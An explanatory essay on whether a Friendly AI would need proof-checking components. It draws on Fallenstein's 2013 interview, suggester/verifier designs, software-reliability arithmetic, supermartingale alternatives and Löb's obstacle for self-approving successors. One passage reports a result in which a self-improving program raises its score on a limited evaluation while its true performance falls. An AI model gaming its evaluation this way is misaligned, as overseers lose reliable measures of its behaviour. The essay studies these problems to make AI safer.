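# Whether a realistic Friendly AI would contain components that perform logical reasoning

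## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence, possibly far more capable than people, whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. Most of the difficulty is in keeping the goals good, because a program that can do AI research could rewrite its own code or build a replacement, which could then do the same. Either step is a self-modification, and the resulting system is a successor. After enough self-modifications, the running system might share very little with the one people wrote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, spent much of the 2010s studying how goals could survive such a series of changes.

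MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, published in August 2013, is a conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, and Fallenstein, a mathematics graduate who had attended two of its workshops. The workshops had studied a toy model, an AI that takes an action only if it can prove mathematically that the action leads to a good outcome. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, stops such an AI from trusting the proofs of a successor that works the same way. Muehlhauser asked whether practical AI would rest on logic and proofs at all. Fallenstein agreed that no realistic AI will be able to prove that its actions turn out well, because it will be uncertain about many things and will have to reason with probabilities. But she argued that an AI that is to keep its goals through billions of rewrites can tolerate only a minute risk at each one,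 and that machine-checked proof is the only way people have of becoming that sure of anything. She therefore thought it "likely" that a Friendly AI would contain "components that do logical reasoning or something that looks very much like it".

Not everyone agreed with the claim, even then. Muehlhauser suggested to Fallenstein that Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford, would try a statistical tool first. Fallenstein herself hoped the workshop theorems would lead to insights that would lead to other insights, but she did not expect a future design to use the theorems directly.

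### What a proof about a program establishes

Abs, a very small program from the tutorial for Dafny, is enough to explain the vocabulary. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in tool for proving programs correct. Abs takes a whole number x and returns its absolute value, y. If x is less than zero, y is −x; otherwise, y is x.

Suppose the programmer wants to be sure that the result is never negative. She first writes a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do. Here the specification is that 0 ≤ y for every x. The proof has two cases. If x < 0, the program returns −x, which is greater than zero. If x ≥ 0, it returns x itself, which is at least zero. These cases cover every whole number, so the specification holds. Tests could check only some of the whole numbers, because there are infinitely many. Proving in this way that a program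 meets its specification is called formal verification.

Those few sentences are a proof in the ordinary sense. A formal proof spells out the same argument from stated axioms in steps so small that a computer can check each one. A proof checker is a small program that accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules, regardless of who or what found it. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces this separation of finding from checking to LCF, a proof program of the 1970s in which an untrusted part produced the evidence and a small trusted part validated it. Current systems such as Lean and Rocq work the same way. Dafny instead uses an automated solver, which saves the programmer work but requires her to rely on a larger piece of software.

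The theorem about Abs is true but rather weak. As the Dafny tutorial points out, a program that returns 0 for every input also meets the specification. To rule that program out, the programmer has to add that y = x when x is zero or more, and that y = −x when x is negative. The verifier catches code that violates the specification, but she still has to get the specification right. This is often easier than writing correct code, because specifications tend to be shorter. Anyone can see which conditions are missing for absolute value, but nobody has the equivalent conditions for "good for humanity".

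A proof also has a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for its conclusion to hold, such as the checker, the hardware and the assumptions. Dafny's whole numbers have no upper or lower limit. Java stores an ordinary integer in 32 bits, so the same few lines of code return a negative result for exactly one input, −2,147,483,648, because its positive counterpart does not fit. The mathematics is sound in both languages, but the assumption that integers have no limit is false in Java. Fallenstein's own example was a cosmic ray hitting a transistor. She proposed proving that the program behaves correctly on an ideal computer, then using error correction and probabilistic reasoning to argue that a real computer will very probably behave the same way.

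These pieces fit together in a design that Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe under the name of suggester and verifier. The system starts with a fallback, a default action for each situation, which may be as modest as doing nothing. A clever component that nobody fully trusts, the suggester, looks for something better. When the system has made an observation o, the suggester may offer an action a, but it must attach a formal proof that

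EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)),

where f(o) is the fallback action and EU is expected utility, the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the system does a. If the proof is faulty or missing, it does f(o). Either way the system does at least as well as its fallback, however stupid or devious the suggester may be, so long as the axioms are true and EU describes the environment correctly.

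That last condition is demanding, and Fallenstein and Soares say that reasoning about the environment through formal logic is not a realistic assumption. The inequality also compares two averages over uncertain outcomes, so an action can pass the check and still end badly. And the verifier enforces only the specification it has, even if its designers intended something else. A verifier that has only the one-line specification will accept "always return 0" as a faster version of Abs, given a proof that 0 ≤ 0.

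### What "a component that performs logical reasoning" can mean

The phrase covers at least four arrangements, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for another.

In design-time proof, designers prove facts about code before anyone runs it. Abs is an example. The finished program does no reasoning; it compares a number with zero and changes the sign if the number is negative. Some of the safety of an AI built this way would come from logical proof, even if none of its components performed logical reasoning.

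A run-time checker, by contrast, is part of the running system. It vets proposed actions or changes and allows only those that come with adequate evidence. Amin, a computer scientist at Harvard, built a current example around an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Those programs can alter the interpreter's rules while they run, but each alteration must come with a proof that whatever worked before still gives the same result. Lean checks the proof. For example, the checker admits a change that makes a number multiply the numbers that follow it, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. It refuses a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists for it. A person, a search procedure or a language model can propose changes. The rules for admitting changes can also be changed, but only through a further checker one level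 up. The guarantee concerns the behaviour of an interpreter, which is far easier to specify than the goals of an AI.

The AI itself can also prove facts about its successors. Logic is then one of the ways the system reasons, and it is reasoning about a program that may be more intelligent than it is. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, presents reliable reasoning by an agent about its future versions as one aspect of keeping a self-improving system in line with human interests.

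Finally, an AI can reason in steps that resemble logic without a proof checker to verify them. Language models do this when they write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps toward an answer. They often go back over those steps, but *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from earlier findings that such models detect only some of their own errors. Better models may detect more, but a model would still reject only the invalid steps it detects, while a proof checker is built to reject all of them.

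Fallenstein meant that the AI would prove things about its successors and that a machine would check the proofs. Her argument leaves little room for "something that looks very much like it" to include unchecked reasoning. Muehlhauser asked her about a man who feels he could safely modify himself many times just by thinking carefully. She thought he was probably wrong, and said that if a human could do it at all, it would be by proving theorems and having a computer check the proofs.

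Her version was also broad. She called logic only one of a Friendly AI's tools and said it would use others to reason about most things in its surroundings, such as chairs. But she expected it to prove theorems about all of its own components, including those that work by machine learning. For instance, it might prove that an image-processing algorithm always finishes within a certain number of steps, or that it performs correctly under assumptions that experience has shown to hold in a very large number of cases. Beyond such proofs, she accepted that the AI might rely on image-processing methods simply because they tend to work, since it can recover from a mistake there. She thought it unlikely to rely on the code that checks whether future rewrites will follow the same goals merely because that code tends to work.

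Muehlhauser was surprised and objected that formal verification scales badly, both in computing time and in the hours people need to write a correct specification. Fallenstein answered that future AIs would be smarter than people and would not tire of long chains of boring lemmas. She added that their designers could give them intuitions about code in a form that translates easily into formal proof. The wide version of her claim depends on that forecast. By 2014, Fallenstein and Soares had worded the claim a little more carefully. They thought it likely that self-improving AIs would use some form of formal logic whenever they wanted very high confidence in a formal property of a successor's source code. This wording allows for parts about which the AI accepts lower confidence.

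In October 2013, in a footnote to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, Muehlhauser wrote that he did not expect anyone to be able, or to need, to verify an entire AI. He suggested that early general-purpose systems might have layers of control, and that their designers might make only the top layer suitable for proofs of correctness. This resembles his comparison, in the interview, with flight-control software, where engineers verify only a few critical parts. Unlike Fallenstein's proposal, Muehlhauser's could still work if proofs cannot cover most of a capable AI. It would fail, however, if the verified top layer could not control the unverified layers beneath it.

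### "Provably Friendly" and the strength of the claim

In the same article, Muehlhauser explains that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people took it for a guarantee. Nobody can be completely certain that a specification of friendliness captures everything we care about, and he thought this specification much harder to write than one for security or safety because it requires a lot of philosophy. The proof itself could also be wrong, as some published security proofs in cryptography have turned out to be. He thought proofs can still give us more confidence than we could otherwise have.

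The misunderstanding had some basis. Critics often accused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, of advocating provably friendly AI, and he had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008. In a 2005 comment, he explained what he tended to mean. A proof is not certain, because the axioms might be inconsistent. But if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, whereas most other arguments become less reliable as they get longer.

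Muehlhauser's article nonetheless contains a far stronger sentence: "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Read literally, this makes proof necessary. A few lines later he describes formal proofs as a useful complement to testing, which hardly anyone would dispute. Fallenstein's "likely" lies between the two, and each of the three versions needs different evidence.

If logical components are necessary, no Friendly AI can do without them. A single self-improving system that kept good goals without such components would refute this, although someone would have to confirm that its goals had stayed good. No number of accidents involving unverified systems can show that logical components are necessary. Showing that would take an argument that every other source of confidence is inadequate, including testing, statistics and methods not yet invented. MIRI later stated the requirement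 more loosely. In a 2015 fundraising post, it expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some components "built from the ground up for safety and transparency", and called extensive testing essential but not sufficient. But a transparent component need not be a logical one. Nate Soares, who wrote the post, said in the discussion below it that he would readily accept a largely statistical answer to the question of how an AI should build its model of the world.

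"Likely" makes the claim a forecast, and whether it holds depends mostly on how large a program people can verify, whether proofs extend to trained neural networks, how much of the work machines can take over, and whether some easier method gives the same confidence. Fallenstein's forecast is also only about Friendly AI. A popular AI product with no proof component is therefore not a counterexample, unless there is good reason to think it would also stay safe through a long series of self-modifications. A verified encryption library inside that product would not confirm her view either, since the library does not check the AI's successors.

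Usefulness is the easiest of the three to test, because engineers can test it on systems that already exist. They can add a checker or a verified layer, count the harmful actions it prevents, and compare the result with what the same effort would have achieved through testing or better training. They also have to count what the system loses when the checker blocks a good action because it lacks a proof. A favourable result would give the forecast some support, since engineers tend to keep what works, but it would give almost none to the claim of necessity.

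## The argument from long chains of self-modification

Fallenstein based her forecast on the number of changes that a self-improving AI would make to itself. In MIRI's interview the argument takes up only a few sentences, so it helps to separate the premises:

1. The AI will change itself a great many times, perhaps billions.
2. Any one of these changes could ruin its goals for good.
3. The failures are independent, so each change brings a fresh chance of ruin.
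4. Testing cannot certify that the risk of a change is small enough for so long a series.
5. Formal proof can.

If all five are true, an AI needs proofs, or a substitute that gives equal confidence, to stay friendly. Because the AI itself makes the changes, it needs a component that finds the proofs or at least checks them.

### How small the risk has to be

Let p be the probability that a single change ruins the goals. The AI gets through one change with probability 1 − p, and through n independent changes with probability (1 − p)^n. For a billion changes and a 99% chance of success, the condition is

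(1 − p)^1,000,000,000 ≥ 0.99.

When p is small, the left side is nearly e^(−np), so np can be at most about 0.01 and p at most about one in 100 billion, the figure Fallenstein gave. If the risk were one in a billion, the AI would have only a 37% chance of keeping its goals to the end. At one in a million, it should expect about a thousand ruinous changes.

Even if the failures are related, the chance of at least one is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, so a billion risks of one in 100 billion come to 1% at most. But the claim that a larger risk per change would be fatal depends on the failures being independent. If there were a 1% chance of a single flaw that made every change fail, such as a mistake in the AI's definition of its own goals, and no other source of failure, the risk would be 1% for each change and still only 1% for the whole series. Real failures are probably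 neither fully independent nor all caused by one flaw, so requiring a risk of one in 100 billion per change is safe but may be stricter than necessary.

The first two premises also leave open which changes to count. Steinhardt remarked in 2013 that nearly any form of learning is self-modification, and that existing AI programs were modifying themselves all the time. Most such changes have little to do with goals. One participant in that year's online discussions imagined an AI that replaces a slow method of sorting lists with a faster one. Both methods return the same list, so the AI's goals stay the same. If only a thousand of the billion changes could affect the goals, the permitted risk for each of those rises to one in 100,000.

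But something must then guarantee that the other changes cannot alter the goals indirectly. Engineers can separate the parts of ordinary software, for example with hardware that stops one program from writing to another's memory. An AI that can rewrite all of itself could remove such a barrier, so a change to the barrier would need as much scrutiny as a change to the goals.

Some mistakes can also be reversed, because a monitor that detects a bad change can restore the previous version. This is much harder when the change affects the monitor itself, or the standard by which the AI judges its own behaviour. Another participant in the discussions contrasted this with people, who often mispredict their own behaviour but manage because they are right on average. A mistaken change to the way an AI makes decisions affects every later decision, so it can do more damage than a mistake about one situation.

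### Why testing falls short

Suppose engineers test a change in N independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/N. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. The table combines this rule with the earlier calculation.

| Changes that could ruin the goals | Permitted risk per change, for a 99% chance of success | Clean trials needed for each change |
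|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

At a tenth of a second per trial, 300 billion trials would take one computer about 950 years, or 10,000 computers five weeks. That might be tolerable for a single change, but the AI would have to do it a billion times. Treating past changes as the trials does not help much either. An AI that has made a billion changes without a failure can estimate that its failure rate is below three in a billion. But if the rate were three in a billion, the AI would have only a 5% chance of getting through the next billion changes.

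Aviation engineers had already run into the same difficulty, because regulators wanted critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait 114,155 years on average to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

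*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In its analysis, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. By the same formula, a 99% chance of getting through the next billion changes would require a clean record of 99 billion changes. An observer who starts with a high opinion of the program needs less evidence, but then most of the confidence comes from that opinion. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, and can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million-hour figure before testing begins.

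Littlewood and Strigini's discussion of repairs comes closer to self-modification. When programmers fix a fault they may introduce a new one, and there is no upper limit on the damage a bad fix can do. The repaired program must therefore run for another long period without failure before anyone can be confident in it. In mechanical engineering, a series of small improvements, each used long enough to build up a record, can sometimes produce an extremely reliable machine. They doubted that this works for complex software, and cited evidence that some large systems reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the program worse as better.

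Combining several imperfect checks could be an easier way to reach a very small risk, but only if the checks rarely miss the same errors. If three checks each miss one bad change in 10,000, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only one bad change in a trillion. Engineers have tried something similar by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. In the best-known experiment, which Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because an input that one programmer handles wrongly is often hard for others too.

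Better versions might fail more independently, but Butler and Finelli showed why no experiment could establish this at the level required. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will still most likely show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would understate the risk a thousandfold. An AI that relies on several fallible checks of its own code would have the same problem.

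The 3/N bound also applies only while conditions stay the same, and more computing power does not change that. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and that they knew of no way to convert results from one environment to another. Self-improvement changes the conditions radically. In Fallenstein's example, an AI early in its development considers a rewrite that must still give the intended results after the AI has become superintelligent and spread through the solar system. People cannot simulate those conditions beforehand, and neither can the AI, because it does not yet have the resources.

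Testing also requires deciding what counts as a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) said in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, but that doubts then shifted to whether the testing equipment and the program that judges the results were trustworthy. For an AI's goals, the judging program would have to recognise a slight corruption that might not affect behaviour until much later. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026), a mathematical study of programs that accept or reject changes to themselves, contains the related result that a self-improving program can raise its score on a limited evaluation in every round while its true performance falls.

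I therefore think the case against testing is strong for changes that affect goals, though it concerns what people can know in advance. Software can be extremely reliable even if no one has proved that it is. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. An AI might likewise keep its goals through a billion unproved changes, but its designers would have had no good reason to expect that.

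### What a proof adds

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave a reason for using proof that resembles his 2005 point about long proofs but applies to long series of self-modifications. If the axioms are true and the AI accepts only changes it can prove safe from those axioms, the billionth change is no riskier than the first. The axioms may be false, but that is a single risk for the whole series, not a new one with each change.

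The difference is easy to see if the total risk has two parts. Let q be the probability that something shared by all the changes is wrong, such as an axiom, the proof checker or the formal specification. Let r be the extra risk that each change brings even if the shared parts are right. The total for n changes is then at most

q + n × r.

Testing can lower r, but n multiplies whatever remains. A correct proof removes r, at least for the property it covers, and leaves q. Designers who are 99% sure of the shared parts can therefore be 99% sure of the whole series, whether it has ten changes or ten billion, without being certain of the axioms to one part in 100 billion. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar distinction in 2011 when they described proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no faults at all, rather than evidence that its failure rate is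 below some hourly limit.

Computers still make physical errors, and those recur at every step. Fallenstein's division of labour, with proof for the ideal computer and error correction for the real one, makes sense because redundancy handles physical faults much better than design faults. Engineers can put three processors in separate cases with separate power supplies, and a cosmic ray that hits one will not usually affect the others. If each processor independently errs once in a million operations, two will err on the same operation about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli considered independence a reasonable assumption for such hardware failures, though they added that nobody can prove or test it. Three processors running the same faulty program will all make the same mistake, so the design needs to be proved correct.

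It is much less clear whether proof can fulfil its role for an AI's goals. The q in the formula includes the chance that the specification fails to capture what people care about. If designers put that chance at 20%, perfect proofs still leave a 20% risk, and reducing r further does almost nothing compared with improving the specification. Littlewood and Strigini were cautious about proof even for ordinary programs. They worried that proofs might contain errors, and that the formal description of a product and its environment might not match the real ones. They thought proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said in 1993 that no such cases existed yet.

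Yudkowsky's claim was also narrower than premise five. He thought that something like mathematical reasoning might suit certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development, particularly early on, when the changes happen inside the predictable environment of a computer chip. When he announced the draft paper, he said its content was very far from how a realistic AI would work. In discussions that year, a defender of the research conceded that the eventual solution might not use theorems at all, though it might still have properties like those of logic.

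A different objection is that a verifier cannot correctly judge every possible change. Fallenstein sketched the standard argument for this in an exchange with Steinhardt. Suppose a procedure could always decide whether a new program is better than the old one. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on itself. If the verdict is "better", the program behaves like the old one, and if the verdict is "not better", it behaves like a real improvement, so the verdict is wrong either way. *The Self-Improvement Problem* extends this kind of limit to self-improving systems. If the proposed programs can refer to themselves, no procedure that always finishes can accept every improvement and reject every other change. This remains true even if the procedure is hidden from whatever proposes the changes. Restricting the evaluation and the number of proposals removes the limit, but the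 guarantee then covers only the restricted score.

Neither Fallenstein nor Steinhardt thought such results ruled out useful verification, because an AI can decline changes that it cannot verify. Steinhardt pointed out that the AI also chooses which changes to propose. It could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and list every group that an action might lead to, including doubtful cases. A computer can check the resulting diagram completely. Or the AI could require a proof with every change. This would exclude some safe changes that cannot be proved safe, which seemed to him a minor restriction.

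He had earlier doubted that an AI would need to prove its self-modifications safe, or that it could, but both of these suggestions use logical reasoning to approve changes. He mainly disputed MIRI's interest in Löb's theorem, which limits what a system can prove about a successor that reasons as it does. Fallenstein replied that the suggested methods suit a program whose behaviour one can trace in detail, but that the first AI would have to approve a successor that goes on to design others, using principles that neither the first AI nor its designers understand.

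### Steinhardt's alternative

Steinhardt argued that logic was not the only way to survive a long series of risky steps. He would first try a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than its present value. For a self-improving AI, the quantity could be a score for the current level of danger. If the score is never negative, starts at 0.01 and reaches 1 if a catastrophe occurs, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1%, however many changes the AI makes to itself.

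To see why, suppose the process stops the first time the score reaches 1. The score's expected value still never rises, so at any later time it is at most 0.01. Let P be the probability that the score has reached 1 by that time. Those cases contribute at least P to the expected value, and the other cases contribute at least 0, so P is at most 0.01.

For instance, suppose each change either doubles the score or reduces it to zero, with equal probability. To get from 0.01 to 1, the score has to double seven times in a row, which has a chance of one in 128, or about 0.8%. None of these changes is nearly as safe as one with a one-in-100-billion risk. The bound holds because an equally large expected movement away from catastrophe balances every expected movement towards it. An AI with a score of 0.01 could even accept a change that has a 0.5% chance of immediate catastrophe, if the score otherwise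 falls to about 0.005.

Fallenstein tried to work out what the score might mean. She imagined a civilisation whose share of the universe's resources can rise or fall, and which dies out if its share ever reaches zero. If its expected share never decreases, the chance that it survives forever is at least as large as its present share. (This is the same theorem, with a high number representing safety instead of danger.) But she thought the condition mostly restated the problem, because it gives the civilisation no method for keeping its expected share from falling. In the interview she accepted that the method allows slightly larger risks in some circumstances. But she said the AI would still need extremely high confidence about most of its rewrites, and that experiments with large samples could not provide it.

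Steinhardt replied that restating the problem was important because a new description suggests new approaches. An AI might take a risk only when it expects to learn something that reduces later risks by at least as much. Its designers could try to write one function that combines the danger to humanity with the AI's information about the world and about what people want, and allow only actions that do not increase the function's expected value. The expected value would be based on probabilities that the designers have reason to think are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

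Small errors in those probabilities matter a great deal over a billion steps. If the true expected score rises by ε at each change while the AI believes that it stays level, the bound of 0.01 becomes 0.01 + nε. With a billion changes, an error of one in 100 billion per change would double the bound to 2%, so Fallenstein's number is also the accuracy that the score needs. Errors in opposite directions may cancel, but not if the AI is always slightly too confident in its own work. One participant asked where the statistical guarantees for each step would come from, since a test result may no longer apply once the context changes. They could come from a proof that the score never rises within a mathematical model of the AI and its surroundings, but Steinhardt's method would then contain the logical reasoning that it was meant to replace. He offered it only as one example of a method other than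 logic, and a better one may exist.

Another participant suggested more simply that the risks could start fairly large if they shrink fast enough. Risks of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to a little over 0.011, so the total never reaches 2%. This is correct, but the tenth change must already have a risk of one in 100 billion, and the eleventh must be ten times safer. A gentler series, in which the nth change has a risk of 0.006/n², adds up to about 1% and falls below one in 100 billion after roughly 25,000 changes. Any total risk of 1% spread over a billion changes averages one in 100 billion per change. Taking more of the risk early helps only if the AI's ability to check its changes improves faster than the changes get harder to check.

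Someone asked why independent risks should shrink without much outside help. The answer was an analogy with China's economy, which stagnated for a long time and later grew much more dependably. But an economy can recover from a bad year, and the argument from long chains is about mistakes that an AI cannot undo.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) formalizes the idea of shrinking risks. It requires the risks of accepting an unsafe change to have a finite sum over an endless series of changes. It also requires the expected number of accepted improvements to grow without limit, since otherwise a system could be safe by refusing everything. A verifier that accepts only safe changes meets the first condition because all its risks are zero. A finite sum guarantees only that the chance of never failing is above zero. For that chance to be 99%,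 the sum has to be about 0.01.

Statistical tests can follow a similar plan. *Gödel machines* are theoretical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025) replaces the proof with a test and gives each test part of a fixed allowance for error. If the tests are valid, the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below a level that the user chooses. So a guarantee for a whole series does not logically require a proof of every change. But "improvement" here means a better result on a specified evaluation, and the paper acknowledges that its short demonstration does not establish the error rate over a long series. Each test also needs enough data for its share of the allowance, so as the series gets longer, it faces the same shortage of evidence that the aviation engineers did.

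### Could careful thought be enough?

Steinhardt had a more basic doubt about the need for proof. People predict their own and others' behaviour somewhat reliably, and they rarely prove anything. He asked why an AI should be so different.

Fallenstein answered that people have never tried anything comparable. A committed environmentalist may come to reject environmentalism, but their brain keeps the same basic design. She pointed out in the interview that people do not become "triangularists", who feel a moral duty to make all everyday tools triangular. Changes to the brain's architecture could produce values that strange. She thought even the difference between a human and a chimpanzee was probably modest compared with the changes a self-improving AI would make to itself.

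After the interview appeared, Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a whole-brain emulation of himself, a computer program that reproduces the working of his brain. The emulation wants to become superintelligent and keep its values, and it considers billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe. She expected that it would end up with very different values or stop working, unless it calculated how much confidence each change required, realised that it could not reach that level, and declined to make a billion changes. Formal proof was again the only way she knew to avoid this. She said that a convincing case that ordinary reasoning would be enough would move her towards thinking that Löb's theorem and similar obstacles would not matter much in practice.

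Steinhardt did not claim that the emulation would succeed. Fallenstein guessed that he saw human reasoning as a sign that there might be another kind of reasoning, closer to human thought than to logic and safe enough for a self-modifying AI. He said this was essentially his view, with some hedges. She thought such reasoning was possible but not very likely, and asked how anyone would find it. He objected that her argument was very abstract, and that the concrete examples he knew from AI and program verification were evidence against it. She could describe toy models that ran into the obstacle, but not a realistic self-rewriting AI, because she could not write down any general AI that operates in the real world.

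I do not think the thought experiment settles much, because it rests on opposing intuitions about something nobody has tried. It does show how much premise five depends on the methods people happen to know. Formal proof is the only known source of such confidence, so it is reasonable to expect a careful designer to use it, but this is weak evidence that no other source exists.

Fallenstein's second outcome, in which the emulation keeps its values by declining to make a billion changes, also suggests a solution that neither of them pursued. If the emulation makes only a thousand changes, it can accept a risk of one in 100,000 for each, which is still demanding but far closer to what engineers can test. It would improve more slowly, however, and a less careful system might overtake it.

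## What a system can prove about its successor

Fallenstein's forecast requires an AI that can prove its successors safe, and each successor must be able to do the same for the next one. The simplest design of this kind fails, however much computing power it has, because of a theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. Numbers can encode any finite text, including a proof in T, so statements about numbers can also describe proofs. For each statement φ, there is a statement □φ that is true exactly when some number encodes a proof of φ in T. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) distinguishes □φ, which can appear inside T's own proofs, from T ⊢ φ, which people write to assert from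 outside T that T proves φ.

Anyone who accepts T's axioms also accepts whatever follows from them, so it is natural to expect T to prove □φ → φ for every φ. Löb showed that T does this only for statements that it can prove anyway:

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

If T proves "if φ is provable in T, then φ", then T also proves φ. Suppose φ is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable in T, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that T is consistent. If T proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

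The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that L is provable, because a program can check the proof. From L and the provability of L, T derives φ. So if L is provable, φ is provable too.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Together with step 2, this gives □L → φ.
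4. But □L → φ is just what L means, so T has now proved L.
5. T therefore proves □L as well, and step 3 then gives φ.

### How the theorem blocks a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* introduced a draft paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who called agents "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. In the simplest version, an agent takes an action a only if it finds a proof in T of Good(a), the statement that the action achieves the agent's goal. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule.

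1. By reading the successor's code, the agent can prove that for every action b, if the successor takes b, then □Good(b).
2. To approve the successor, the agent has to prove that for every action b, if the successor takes b, then Good(b).
3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □Good(b) → Good(b) for every action that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for an action only if it already proves that the action is good.

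The agent would therefore have to determine the merits of all those actions in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought that a useful theory of self-modification must not require this. If an agent could work out everything its successor will do, it would gain little from building it, because the successor would be no smarter. They called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

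An agent may be unable to prove even that its successor will avoid disaster. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, each agent in a series can continue, quit or explode. Each agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic that an option yields at least a certain reward, starting with the highest rewards. Sensible agents would continue indefinitely. But before an agent can prove that continuing is a good idea, it must prove that the next agent won't explode. The next agent would explode only if it found a proof that exploding yields a high reward. Exploding obviously yields a low reward, so such a proof could exist only if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The agent therefore cannot rule out the explosion, even though people who trust arithmetic can see that it will never happen.

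Despite this obstacle, a successor that follows the same rule is exactly as safe as the agent that builds it, provided T's axioms are true. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, describe how the agent would ideally reason: the successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, and so the successor's reasoning is sound. Human designers make this inference without noticing, but an agent that may act only on proofs in T cannot make it.

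An obvious remedy is to let the agent believe that T is sound without proving it. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes this, on the grounds that people rely on their own reasoning without being able to prove it sound. The belief would stay outside the logic, as a view about how the logic relates to the world, and the agent would revise it if experience contradicted it. A commenter replied that such an agent can trust others that reason in T, but not others that also hold the extra belief, so it still cannot trust a copy of itself. The author answered that a subordinate needs only to produce proofs in T and need not believe anything about T. That is true of a subordinate that only supplies proofs, but a successor also has to approve its own successors.

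### Why weaker successors are a poor solution

Let T+1 be the theory T with added axioms that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T+1 can approve a successor that reasons in T. T+2 likewise adds axioms for the soundness of T+1, and so on. An agent that starts with T+n can have n generations of successors, each with a weaker theory than the last, but no more. Starting with an infinite tower, T+ω, does not help, because the first agent must still choose some finite n for its successor. Much longer towers exist, but every descending path through them ends after finitely many steps.

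Each successor also has less mathematical ability than its predecessor. In one puzzle, a player fights a hydra that can grow new heads whenever the player cuts one off. The player eventually wins with any strategy. Peano arithmetic proves this for hydras of any particular height, but it cannot prove it for all heights. The general proof is easy with the added axioms, because Peano arithmetic proves each case and the axioms imply that whatever it proves is true.

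A designer could make the loss at each step negligible in practice by choosing an n larger than the number of changes the AI will ever make, but two problems would remain. An agent uses up a level whenever a plan depends on proofs it will find later, even if nobody changes its code. It would also have to reject any successor that uses the same theory or a stronger one, so a self-improving AI could not approve improvements to its own mathematics.

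### Partial escapes

If the rule were loosened so that a proof of future approval was enough, the check would approve every action, including those that cause explosions. Suppose an action qualifies if it is good, or if T proves that it qualifies. By the second condition, T can prove "if T proves that the action qualifies, then it qualifies". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that the action qualifies, whatever the action is.

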